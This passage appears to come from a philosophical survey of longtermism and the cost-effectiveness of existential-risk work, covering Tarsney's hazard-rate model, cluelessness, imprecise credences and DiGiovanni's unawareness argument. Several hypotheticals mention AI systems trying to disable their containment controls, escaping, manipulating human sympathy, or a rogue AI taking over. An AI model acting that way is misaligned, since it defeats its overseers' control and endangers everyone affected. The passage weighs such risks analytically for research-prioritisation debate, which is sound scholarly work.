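| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |

At a rate of 0.00001 in the expanding case, 99% of the value arrives within about a million years, sooner than talk of billions of years would suggest.

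The steady-state threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs, and how much risk the money removes can matter as much as how long humanity lasts. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and the Earth one day supports a hundred times as much welfare as it does now, the threshold rises to 0.006 per year. A constant 20% risk per century is about 0.0022 per year, so with these inputs the existential-risk spending would be the better choice even in Thorstad's permanently dangerous world.

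Tarsney's constant rate does not rule out a time of perils. He thinks the hypothesis is plausible but speculative, and because his model starts a thousand years from now, any dangerous period may largely be over by then. His rate is therefore closer to Thorstad's later risk than to today's risk.

### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows the rate, so the value of existential-risk spending should be averaged across the possible rates, not calculated from a best guess or an average rate. Suppose humanity expands, and someone is 99.9% sure that the rate is 0.01 per year and gives the remaining 0.1% to a rate of 0.000001. The average rate is very close to 0.01, and at that rate the spending is nearly worthless next to public health. But the average value of the spending is about 47,000 times that of public health, because almost all of that value comes from the 0.1% chance of a very stable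 civilisation.

Uncertainty about the rate of catastrophe also makes the effective rate fall over time. A civilisation that has lasted a million years probably didn't have a high rate, so its chance of surviving the next thousand years is better than it looked at the start.

Tarsney applies the same reasoning to both of his cases. He gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to expansion into space and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance to a rate of 0.000001 or lower. This combined chance of one in a million is enough to make the existential-risk spending at least 47 times as good as public health spending. Adding small chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of digital minds raises that multiple to more than a hundred billion.

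Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it can depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. One reviewer told him that the chance of the most extravagant scenarios might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove their contribution. Tarsney calls that overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle it. The same uncertainty that protects Chappell's argument against Thorstad's model therefore also supports giving weight to the far future here, and the outcome depends just as much on personal judgement.

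### Knowing the direction of the effect

Tarsney models how long an act's benefit lasts, and assumes that the act is beneficial. The figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is the probability of survival with the existential-risk spending minus the probability with the public health spending, and it could be negative if the research made a disaster more likely. Tarsney notes this but assumes that the figure is positive, reasoning that people would not consider the spending as a way to protect humanity unless they judged that it would help. He also assumes that a reasonable person can put a single number on such probabilities.

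Under these assumptions, ordinary doubt about whether the spending lowers or raises the risk has a limited effect in the expanding case but a much more serious one in the steady-state case. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the spending lowers the risk by some amount and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. In the expanding case, this lowers the threshold rate only from 0.000135 to about 0.00009 per year, because a slightly more stable civilisation makes up for the smaller reduction. In the steady-state case, the threshold falls below one in a billion per year.

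However, the calculation depends on the 60% figure. If we know only that the chance of helping is between 45% and 60%, the expected reduction could be positive or negative, and multiplying it by a longer or larger future only widens the gap between the highest and lowest estimates.

The model also assumes that survival stays good. But a civilisation's institutions and morals might drift between good and terrible over millions of years, making the expected value of preserving it close to zero. Tarsney doubts that the good and the bad would balance so exactly, but he thinks the possibility deserves investigation. Because he counts any intelligent civilisation as a success, an AI that killed everyone and then built its own civilisation would not count as a loss in the model.

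## Cluelessness about distant consequences

Tarsney assumes that people can tell whether an act makes humanity's survival more or less likely. The philosopher James Lenman had already argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that people usually know far too little about the future to judge an act by its consequences. He pointed out that the largest effects of almost any act lie too far in the future for anyone to foresee, so nobody knows whether the act does more good than harm overall. Lenman was objecting to consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. His objection also threatens the expected-value argument for preventing extinction, because nearly all the value in that argument lies in the distant future.

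### Small acts and later births

Lenman's objection rests on how easily a small event changes who is later born. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the example of stopping on the way home to help an old woman across the road. For the rest of the day, the woman and her helper reach every place at slightly different times than they otherwise would have, so they delay or hurry other people, who affect others in turn. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so the parents have a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do then depends partly on the decision to stop. One person's life usually makes far more difference to the world than one safe crossing, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

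An act that looks plainly good can have terrible effects. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) repeats a story about Johann Kühberger, a music director at the cathedral in Passau, who told his successor that as a boy he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

In its summary of Lenman's argument, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* calls the foreseeable consequences of such acts "a drop in the ocean". Lenman infers that consequentialism can't guide anyone and is therefore inadequate as an ethical theory. A reply, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that people have to settle what matters before they ask how well they can track it. This argument may rescue consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't show which act to choose.

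Greaves rejects two arguments that the unforeseeable effects are not so large. Some philosophers have suggested that an act's effects shrink with time, like ripples on a pond, but in the example of the births they grow. Others have suggested that the good and bad effects cancel out. Some cancelling is almost certain, but the theory of random walks implies that what remains tends to get larger as effects accumulate. If each effect is worth plus or minus one unit at random, the total is on average about 80 units from zero after 10,000 effects and about 800 after a million.

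### Simple cluelessness

Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better total consequences than another. But people have to choose by expected value, and she thinks the problem often disappears when they do. For every story in which helping an old woman across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If each act has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the dictator, the danger lowers the expected value of both by the same amount. The unforeseeable effects then cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because the woman crosses safely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

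Lenman objects that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, a rule that assigns possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the rule gives contradictory results. Someone who knows only that a book's cover has a single colour could give red a probability of one half, by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or one tenth, by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because medical researchers rely on similar reasoning whenever they interpret a trial. This reply seems good enough in the case of the old woman, since the two stories about the dictator match in every detail except the act that starts them.

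### Complex cluelessness

The effects don't cancel so neatly when there are specific reasons to expect good ones and other specific reasons to expect bad ones. Greaves calls it complex cluelessness when people have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than another's, some reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

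Mogensen's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it saves young children, but saving children also affects population size. The survivors may have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to live may choose to have fewer. Mogensen reports conflicting research on the net effect. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now makes the population smaller, while some studies find that births fall by less than deaths do.

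It isn't clear which result would be better, either. More people may put more strain on the environment and make it harder for the poorest countries to develop, but larger populations have historically coincided with more technical innovation. The evidence on whether reducing malaria speeds up economic growth is also mixed. Greaves adds that governments may provide less health care if foreign donors pay for it. Any of these effects could be larger than the benefit to the children.

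Unlike the stories about the dictator, the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few don't mirror each other. Greaves therefore sees no reason to give the two sides equal credence, and the fact that the debate is unresolved isn't one.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, traces the difference mainly to the way an act causes its effects. Helping the old woman leads to a particular child's birth only because countless other details of that day are exactly as they are. A small change in any of them would break the connection. Smoking, by contrast, causes lung cancer in people with very different genes and histories. Someone who has reason to suspect that an act has large distant effects of this more robust kind usually can't assume that those effects balance.

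*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Greaves doubts how deep a problem complex cluelessness is, because everyday decisions have the same structure. People choose a job or decide whether to have children with good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and most aren't paralysed. But someone who takes the wrong job can often find out and leave, whereas a donor will never learn how a bednet affected the world's population in the year 3000.

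### When a credence is a range

One response to complex cluelessness is to make a best guess. The donor settles on a probability that population growth is harmful, works out the expected values and gives accordingly. The guess may be fragile, meaning that a little more evidence would change it a lot. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, understands complex cluelessness as this kind of fragility. On this approach the donor has good reason to look for more evidence, but can still rank the charities in the meantime.

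The alternative is an imprecise credence, which is the set of all probability functions that the evidence leaves open. Each function gives one exact probability to every relevant possibility. *Should you go with your best guess* defends imprecise credences as an often rational way to represent uncertainty. On this view, if the evidence doesn't favour 60% over 40%, someone who picks 50% is claiming to know more than they do.

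People with imprecise credences need a new way to rank acts, because each probability function in their set may give an act a different expected value. Under a rule called maximality, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. An act is permissible as long as no alternative is better in this sense.

Suppose a donor can spend $4,000 on bednets, which saves one life, or on a pleasant cause whose value is close to zero. The bednets also have an effect on population that is either as good as saving ten lives or as bad as losing ten. The donor's credence contains just two probability functions.

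| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the population effect is good | 60% | 40% |
| Expected value of the population effect, in lives | +2 | −2 |
| Life saved directly | +1 | +1 |
| Total for bednets | +3 | −1 |
| Total for the minor cause | 0 | 0 |

Bednets are better on function A and worse on function B, so maximality ranks neither option above the other. A donor with a single credence of 50% would put the expected population effect at zero and choose bednets.

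Being unranked is different from being equally good. If the two causes were exactly equal, a small improvement to either would make it the better choice. But if the bednets saved one and a half lives directly instead of one, their total on function B would still be −0.5, and the causes would remain unranked. The problem gets worse as the population effect grows. If that effect were worth a thousand lives instead of ten, the totals for bednets would be +201 and −199, and the life saved directly would hardly affect them.

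Greaves doubts that saying either act is permissible captures what is troubling about such cases. In an old story, Buridan's ass starves because it can't choose between two equally good options, although it could have picked either without regret. Greaves finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether each act is permissible. A donor would then have nothing to settle the choice and no assurance that both options are permissible.

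### Choosing between charities

Mogensen uses maximality to argue that people who want to do the most good may have no reason to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, to Make-A-Wish, an American charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Peter Singer and other effective altruists regard the choice as easy, because an average wish costs about $7,500, more than it costs to save a child's life with bednets.

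According to Mogensen, comparing the charities is easy only if we ignore the distant future. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all the difference in their expected value comes from their long-run effects, including their effects on extinction risk. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, as in Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious calculation, changing the probability of extinction by one in a hundred trillion matters as much as saving one life. Reducing malaria affects population, technology and the environment, and any of these could change extinction risk by that much in either direction.

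Mogensen thinks the evidence about these effects is so thin that a rational person's set of functions will include at least one that puts Make-A-Wish ahead. Maximality then gives that person no reason to prefer bednets. He can't prove that the set must be so wide, and relies on intuition. He doesn't recommend giving to Make-A-Wish. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings, but says he knows of no decision theory that supports them and takes both the long term and the depth of our uncertainty seriously.

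Maximality has problems too, since it can permit people to pass up a certain gain. Mogensen describes a case from the philosopher Adam Elga in which someone offers two bets in quick succession. The first, say, pays $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but maximality permits someone whose credence in rain runs from 20% to 80% to turn down both, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range. A rule that ranks acts by their lowest expected value can avoid this, but it makes people act as if the most pessimistic estimate were always correct.

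Another alternative permits an act only if it comes out best on at least one function. With just two charities, this gives the same answer as maximality. But if bednets do harm by increasing the population, a family planning charity might do more good than either bednets or Make-A-Wish. On each function, some charity might do better than Make-A-Wish, even if it isn't always the same one. The stricter rule would then forbid giving to Make-A-Wish, while maximality could still allow it. The stricter rule would make frivolous choices harder to defend, but donors couldn't use it to choose among the serious charities.

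Mogensen also doubts that maximality would require anyone to work on extinction risk, for instance by raising awareness of the dangers from AI. Nobody can observe whether such work succeeds over thousands of years, and people's guesses about untested projects have often proved wrong when checked.

### Greaves and MacAskill's reply

Greaves and MacAskill agree that the distant effects of trivial choices, such as where to shop, plausibly cancel out in expectation. Their claim that AI safety work is more likely to succeed than to backfire is about the work's intended effect, not accidental effects such as changes in who is born centuries later.

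They take no position on whether credences should ever be imprecise, but argue that a plausible range wouldn't undermine their conclusion. For example, they don't think any reasonable set of credence functions includes one on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100, which is fewer than bednets save. They admit that this is less clear than their claim that someone with a single credence function would be unreasonable to accept such an estimate.

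That admission is important because, under maximality, AI safety ranks above bednets only if every reasonable probability function ranks it higher, so a critic needs just one that doesn't. An estimate of 0.001 lives is still a benefit, but if a reasonable function makes the work slightly more likely to backfire than to succeed, its expected value on that function is negative. Greaves and MacAskill's reply works against someone who insists that the chances of success and harm are equal, but a person with imprecise credences only declines to rule that out.

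Greaves and MacAskill also point out that society could pay for research into how best to influence the far future, or save its money until a good opportunity appears. The research could narrow the range of reasonable probabilities. But it would also have unforeseeable effects, and researchers can't test predictions about the distant future, so the most important part of the range might stay as wide as before.

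### Schwitzgebel's infinite argument

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further than Greaves or Mogensen by arguing that decisions should give no weight to effects more than a billion years away. Tarsney lets the benefits of an act fade at a steady rate, but Schwitzgebel doesn't think anyone can justifiably expect a benefit worth counting at that distance. He offers three arguments.

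The first begins with physics. He thinks the most straightforward reading of current theory is that the universe lasts forever, and that in endless time random fluctuations will produce new galaxies, some of them inhabited. Raising a hand moves particles that move other particles, without end. After an unimaginably long time, one displaced photon makes an astronomer's career, and another causes a war by giving a diplomat cancer. Almost every act would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

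Compare giving a million dollars to a good charity, with an ordinary benefit of m, with using the money to burn down the house of a neighbour who has an annoying dog, with an ordinary benefit of n. Their expected values are

m + ∞ − ∞ and n + ∞ − ∞,

and neither is a defined number. It doesn't help to assume that good outweighs bad in the long run, because m + ∞ and n + ∞ are equal. Nor does it help to doubt the physics. If someone gives this picture of the universe a credence of only 0.1%, the expected value of the charity is 0.999m + 0.001(∞ − ∞), which is still undefined.

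This problem affects far more people than longtermists. Anyone who tries to count all the effects of their acts will be unable to rank charity above arson, so everyone who uses expected value needs some way to exclude infinite effects. Defenders of present sacrifice can use the same method as everyone else, such as counting effects only until the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy is left. Schwitzgebel calls this reasonable but a significant concession. If they ignore everything after heat death because nobody can foresee it, they will find it harder to object when Schwitzgebel chooses an earlier cutoff for the same reason.

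### Dolphins and nuclear war

Schwitzgebel's second argument is that people have no idea which present acts would make the world better in a billion years. He illustrates it with two stories that support the opposite of what longtermists recommend.

In the dolphin argument, humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years and to wreck the planet for many other species in the process. If people instead stopped having children now, dolphins and other animals could thrive without them. Let a year on Earth be worth X with humans and other thriving species, X/100 with the other species but no humans, and X/200 after humans have wrecked the planet. Over a billion years, destruction 10,000 years from now gives

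10⁴ × X + 10⁹ × X/200 ≈ 5 million X,

while a peaceful exit now gives

10⁹ × X/100 = 10 million X.

By this calculation, human extinction is now twice as good as survival. But the result is easily reversed, because a billion years with humans would be worth 1,000 million X. Survival is the better bet if humanity has more than about a 0.5% chance of lasting that long. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and answers that a wiser and more peaceful species, perhaps descended from dolphins or bonobos, might evolve if humans were gone. If that species would be as valuable as humanity, the comparison depends on whether humanity's chance of lasting a billion years exceeds the new species' chance by about half a percentage point, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

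The nuclear catastrophe argument starts from the longtermists' own view that people take existential risk too lightly. A nuclear war might teach them to take it seriously. Schwitzgebel supposes that a war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but that if it doesn't, the survivors are so much more careful that existential risk falls from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. The chance of surviving those hundred centuries is then

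0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13.3% without the war, and

0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14.0% with it.

The war appears to make humanity slightly safer, but the lesson has to last more than 50 centuries, about as long as recorded history, to make up for the 5% risk. If the lesson lowered the risk per century only to 1.95%, the war would bring no gain even over the full 10,000 years.

Schwitzgebel wants to show how easy it is to invent a story about the next billion years and attach numbers to it, not to argue for war or extinction. He thinks we have little basis for choosing between such stories, and he denies that the usual one is even slightly more probable. He notes that odds of just 50.1% to 49.9% in favor of a good outcome would revive the longtermist argument, because the stakes are so large. He suggests that we might treat good and bad outcomes of any given size as exactly equally likely, or conclude that expected-value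 calculations are more misleading than useful here.

Chappell (2022) had already answered an earlier version of the argument in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*. He sees no reason to give a surprising story about a disaster's benefits as much credence as the ordinary expectation that the disaster is bad. A drowning child might grow up to be another Hitler, but nobody should think that saving the child is as likely to do harm as good. He also does not expect a rebuilt civilisation to learn from a war in its distant past, since today's governments barely invest in preventing the next pandemic. Chappell thinks acts that increase humanity's knowledge, wealth and ability to solve problems should count as good for the long term unless there is strong evidence otherwise.

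Schwitzgebel replied in the comments that greater abilities also make it easier for humanity to destroy itself, and that technology has plausibly made extinction more likely in the 21st century than in the 17th. Chappell agreed that particular technologies can be dangerous but regarded these as special cases that need their own explanation. This answer is less reassuring about AI, because people who want to slow it down believe it is such a case.

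Chappell seems right that nuclear war doesn't deserve an even chance of being good for humanity, since the story in which it helps requires survivors to stay more careful for thousands of years. But more ordinary doubts remain even if we reject that extravagant story. Schwitzgebel's proposal to treat good and bad outcomes as exactly balanced is also hard to justify. His stories are cases of complex cluelessness, with different kinds of reasons on each side, and Greaves finds no basis for equal credences in such cases. If the credences are imprecise instead, the far future still matters to the calculation. It can leave us unable to rank war and peace, even though war would be terrible for everyone alive, unless we have an independent reason to ignore such distant effects.

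### Negligible chances

In his third argument, Schwitzgebel grants that we can guess which acts will help, but he thinks the benefit after a billion years is still too small to count. Suppose a $100,000 donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra happy lives after that time, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of leading to ten trillion, and so on. Each step adds one expected life, so the total is five lives if the number of descendants can't exceed 10¹⁶, and 39 if the limit is 10⁵⁰.

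But the total depends heavily on the assumed chances. If the chance of a trillion lives is one in ten quadrillion, and the probability falls twentyfold each time the number of lives grows tenfold, the sum is

1/10,000 + 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + … = 2/10,000 of a life,

even with no limit on the number of descendants. Schwitzgebel finds the smaller chances more believable. A single vote in an election with ten million voters has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive, and he thinks that an act's chance of producing a trillion extra lives a billion years later must be many orders of magnitude lower. If the causal chain has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in 10¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰. Even if it has only a 1% chance of breaking in every million years, it has about a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion.

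For extinction, however, these are claims about the hazard rate. Once an act has prevented extinction, its effect lasts as long as humanity survives and doesn't depend on a long series of other lucky events. A 50% chance of the effect ending each century is therefore a 50% risk of extinction per century, far higher than even Thorstad's pessimist assumes. A 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years can still carry a large expected value, because it is multiplied by the number of people who might live after that. If that number is 10²⁴, the expected value is about 4 × 10¹⁹ lives.

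The argument also doesn't apply to the first billion years. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴ lives, covers only about a million years on Earth. To refute the case based on it, a critic has to show that the effects of present acts become negligible or impossible to judge long before the year one billion.

### Whether to guess at all

Some longtermists accept that estimates of the very distant future are poor but think a careful person can still make them, discount them heavily and act on what remains. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), Schwitzgebel replies that it is better not to guess at all. Guessing takes effort that may be worth more than the tiny expected benefit, and it adds error. Schwitzgebel thinks billion-year forecasts have little more value than horoscopes, and a person who has weighed the next thousand years will choose worse on average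 if a horoscope then changes the decision. People could in theory give such a forecast the tiny weight it deserves, but they will probably give it more once they have calculated that an act might save trillions of lives. They may also use the forecast to justify what they already wanted to do.

This is a sensible warning about elaborate forecasts, but the case for preventing extinction depends only on the simple forecast that humanity won't return if it dies out.

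Schwitzgebel supports much of what longtermists recommend in practice, because he thinks it makes sense when judged over the next few hundred years. A nuclear war would plausibly be bad over a thousand years, which is too short a time for the descendants of dolphins to build a civilisation on their own. He thinks the risks from AI and climate change are worth taking seriously for our grandchildren's sake and, much more tentatively, for people six centuries from now. Effects are hard to predict even over a thousand years. A medieval scholar would have had little hope of foreseeing how new farming methods or Church policies would affect the world today.

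That shorter horizon can still justify some present sacrifice. If ten billion people live in each of the next ten centuries, 10¹¹ lives are at stake. If, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion, it saves 0.1 lives in expectation, four times as many as the same amount spent on bednets. This calculation ignores other causes of extinction and still assumes that the spending lowers the risk, but it doesn't depend on space settlement or a billion-year forecast.

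### Is preventing extinction different?

An act to prevent extinction can affect the distant future only if it makes extinction less likely and survival makes the distant future different. Simple cluelessness doesn't apply to the second condition, because extinction would be permanent whatever the weather or traffic on the day it happened, even though the identities of future people depend on countless such accidents. In Friederich's terms, the causal link between survival and a different future is robust. Schwitzgebel concedes that if someone could completely destroy the Earth, it would be reasonable to expect the next billion years to be much worse as a result. Whether the future would be good on balance is a separate question.

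It is much harder to know whether an act makes extinction less likely, and here we are often complexly clueless again. Even with asteroids, where the evidence is some of the best in the field, a tiny side effect could cancel the benefit of looking for them. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that finding the remaining large asteroids would lower extinction risk by about three in a trillion, so the survey would do more harm than good if it raised the risk from misused deflection technology by more than that.

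Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a billion dollars of AI safety work lowers the risk by one in 100,000. A side effect would therefore have to be about three million times as large to cancel the benefit. But AI safety work has more ways to cause harm. Methods that make AI systems easier to control also make them more useful, which may attract money and speed up their development. A company that pauses for safety may let a less careful rival take the lead. Unlike the stories about the old woman, these are specific reasons to expect harm, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against the reasons to expect a benefit.

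In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) stressed that evidence can guide donors only so far. Friederich reads her response to cluelessness as advice to choose projects that aim at the long term from the start. He argues that this doesn't avoid the problem and can make it worse, because the effects of a serious attempt to shape the distant future are inherently hard to predict, and such attempts are prone to backfire. This objection is strongest against plans to change institutions or values over centuries. It has less force against an act that removes a known and immediate danger, since fewer things can go wrong between the act and its result.

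Whether the act is a case of complex cluelessness therefore depends on how it is supposed to work. Suppose engineers find that an AI system is trying to disable the controls that keep it contained, and they shut it down. They may not know how much they have lowered the risk, but they have probably lowered it on every reasonable probability function. A large grant for general AI research, made in the hope that safety will improve faster than capability, may lower the risk on some reasonable probability functions and raise it on others. Someone who goes with their best guess may still support the grant if they think it a little more likely to help than to harm. Someone who accepts imprecise credences and maximality can't rank it above doing nothing unless they can show that no reasonable estimate has it raising the risk.

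## Unawareness: consequences nobody has thought of

The donors in the last section knew they were unsure whether bednets would raise or lower the population, and whether either change would be good or bad. Calculating an expected value requires a list of possible outcomes, with a probability and a value for each. For the far future, this list is incomplete, and many of its entries are too vague to value. This is called unawareness, and it differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but not which will happen.

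Unawareness does little harm in small decisions. Insulating the bare pipe is worth $40 more to the homeowner than it costs, and even a 0.1% chance of an unforeseen $10,000 cost would lower the expected benefit by only $10. Unawareness matters much more when an act affects the far future. Suppose the outcomes that someone has thought of make up 90% of the probability and are worth +10 on average, contributing +9 to the act's expected value. The remaining 10% is a catch-all for everything else. If the catch-all could be worth anything from −200 to +200, the act's expected value lies between −11 and +29.

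The outcomes on the list are hard to value too. "A misaligned superintelligence takes over" covers an enormous number of possible futures. In some, the AI fills the galaxy with happy minds, in others it fills it with suffering ones, and in others nothing in the galaxy feels anything. The value of the entry depends on how likely each kind of future is, which nobody knows.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that people are badly unaware of what their actions could lead to. They imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future and tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because the benefits of science had never occurred to them. But they treat this much like any other lack of information. They think people can give a probability and a value to the catch-all for consequences nobody has thought of, and act on the total. That works if there is some reason to choose one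 value for the catch-all over another, and they don't say what that reason would be.

### DiGiovanni's argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, turned this problem into a general argument in a 2025 essay series and restated it more briefly in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (2026). The argument concerns impartial reasons, which count everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live. It has three premises.

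1. The normative premise: to prefer one act to another for its total impartial consequences, people need grounds to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
2. The conceptual premise: if people understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no grounds to expect the ideal version to rank the first act above the second, below it or level with it.
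3. The empirical premise: people do understand the consequences of any two acts that coarsely, if only because of unawareness.

Nobody is therefore justified in preferring any act to any other because of its total consequences, considered impartially, whether the act is AI safety research, providing bednets or staying at home.

DiGiovanni points out that people have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, which can still guide someone who has no idea about an act's total consequences, so his argument does not recommend doing nothing. He argues against the claim that an act is better for the world as a whole, which defenders of present sacrifice make when they multiply a reduction in risk by 10²⁴ lives.

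His formal version uses imprecise credences and maximality, the rule Mogensen used to compare charities. Each reasonable way of filling in the missing details gives an act a different expected value. DiGiovanni adds a reason to think the range of these values is very wide, because so little constrains what people may assume about outcomes they have never considered.

### An AI safety project in numbers

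The 2025 series applies the argument to work on AI control, meaning methods for stopping an AI system from doing serious harm even if its goals are bad. DiGiovanni assumes that the world may soon settle permanently into one of four kinds of future. This work shifts probability among them, and its expected value is the sum of each shift multiplied by the value of that future. He calls his figures wild guesses, and the values are in arbitrary units.

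| Future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The first column includes harmful changes because control research might speed up AI development, make companies complacent or draw people away from better projects. The last row includes futures in which nobody from Earth settles space, though alien civilisations may.

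Suppose the project works as intended and cuts the chance of a rogue AI future by two points. One point goes to benevolent humans, 0.9 to "anything else" and 0.1 to malevolent humans. If the rogue AI future is worth 0.7, the benevolent human one 2, "anything else" 0 and the malevolent human one −0.2, the project is worth

−2% × 0.7 + 1% × 2 + 0.9% × 0 + 0.1% × (−0.2) = +0.0058.

If the benevolent human future is worth 0.2 instead of 2, which is still within the range, the total falls to −0.0122, even though the project has done exactly what its designers wanted. The project breaks even when the benevolent human future is worth about 1.42, twice as much as the rogue AI future, because only half of the probability taken from the rogue AI future goes to the benevolent human one.

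That result depends on the surprising assumption that a rogue AI's civilisation could be worth more than three times as much as a benevolent human one. Anyone who rejects this can narrow the range. If the rogue AI future is worth nothing, the total returns to +0.0018, even with the low value for the benevolent human future.

DiGiovanni's other cases don't need that assumption. In one, a rogue AI future is worth 0, a benevolent human future 0.6, a malevolent human future −0.1 and any other future 0.5. If the project lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by half a percentage point and the chance of any other future by one point, it is worth +0.0005. If it instead raises the chance of a rogue AI future by half a point and lowers the chance of any other future by two points, it is worth −0.0045. In the last case, the project lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by 0.2 points. If all of that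 probability shifts to benevolent human futures, the project is worth +0.0010. If four-fifths of it shifts to other futures, which are slightly bad in this case, the project is worth −0.0003.

Taking the middle of every range gives a total of about +0.0019 in favour of the project. DiGiovanni rejects this method because he sees no reason to think the middle of a range of guesses is more accurate than any other point in it. But he can't prove from these numbers that every value in the ranges is reasonable, and readers who think his ranges are too generous to rogue AI or too pessimistic about safety research will find the project easier to defend.

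### Do the unknown effects cancel?

MacAskill argues that the good and bad effects nobody can foresee cancel out in expectation, as in Greaves's simple cluelessness. If that were true of everything people are unaware of, the empirical premise would be false, because the catch-all would have the same value whatever anyone did.

DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they cancel out exactly. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and assumes the campaign's unknown effects add up to zero. They then discover that the campaign might help a hostile AI win human sympathy and take over. This discovery should presumably change what they expect from the effects they still haven't found. But it is unclear whether finding one bad effect makes others more likely, or by how much. People also tend to notice possibilities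 that interest them or that their friends talk about, so the ones they know of may be unrepresentative of the rest.

Robi Rahman, commenting on the summary, suggested that if people can learn from new discoveries which way their estimates are biased, they can correct the estimates and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries point in several directions and that nobody knows how to add them up. Rahman's suggestion would still help where the evidence is more one-sided. For example, if many people had searched hard for ways a safety measure could backfire and had found only far-fetched ones, that would be some evidence that no serious ones exist.

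### Are best guesses better than chance?

Lewis agrees that the unknown consequences are unlikely to cancel neatly, but thinks people can still guess which acts do more good. Forecasters do better than chance on hard questions about world politics, and he argues that similar thinking should make these guesses slightly better than worthless. That is enough when the stakes are high. If a guess about whether an act would save or lose a million lives is right 51% of the time, following it saves 20,000 lives in expectation.

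According to DiGiovanni, nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences are right more often than not. He accepts the forecasting research as weak evidence that they are. But he also points to biases in which consequences people think of and to the complexity of what they are trying to predict, and he finds no clear way to weigh the two sides. In the example, the guess might be right 51% of the time or 49%, and following it might save 20,000 lives or lose 20,000.

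Forecasting seems more useful for estimating how a safety project changes the risk from AI than for estimating what the future is worth. People can find out within months whether a control method stops a system from escaping, and they can track how accurate their forecasts were, but nobody will ever check whether a civilisation run by that system would have been worth 0.2 or 0.7. Lewis's argument therefore supports the estimates of risk much better than the estimates of value.

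### Choosing anyway

Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to decide despite their doubts. Some critics conclude from this that no two acts are truly incomparable. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason to choose one act over another. Having to call heads or tails, for example, gives someone no evidence about how the coin will land.

He is right about that, but the answer also limits what his argument can achieve. Someone who works on AI risk and admits to having no idea whether that work is best for the universe can carry on for other reasons. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks their reason still matters, because people who carry on for lack of a better proposal will be readier to change course when somebody offers one than people who believe they have weighed all the consequences.

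DiGiovanni doesn't think the argument rules out ordinary decisions, which people also make without complete lists of outcomes. A rough understanding is good enough, he replies, when the answer doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This is usually true when people understand how an act works and have succeeded with similar acts before. Plumbers know why pipes burst and have seen insulation prevent it. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence or space settlement, and longtermists have repeatedly found new considerations that reversed their view of what helps.

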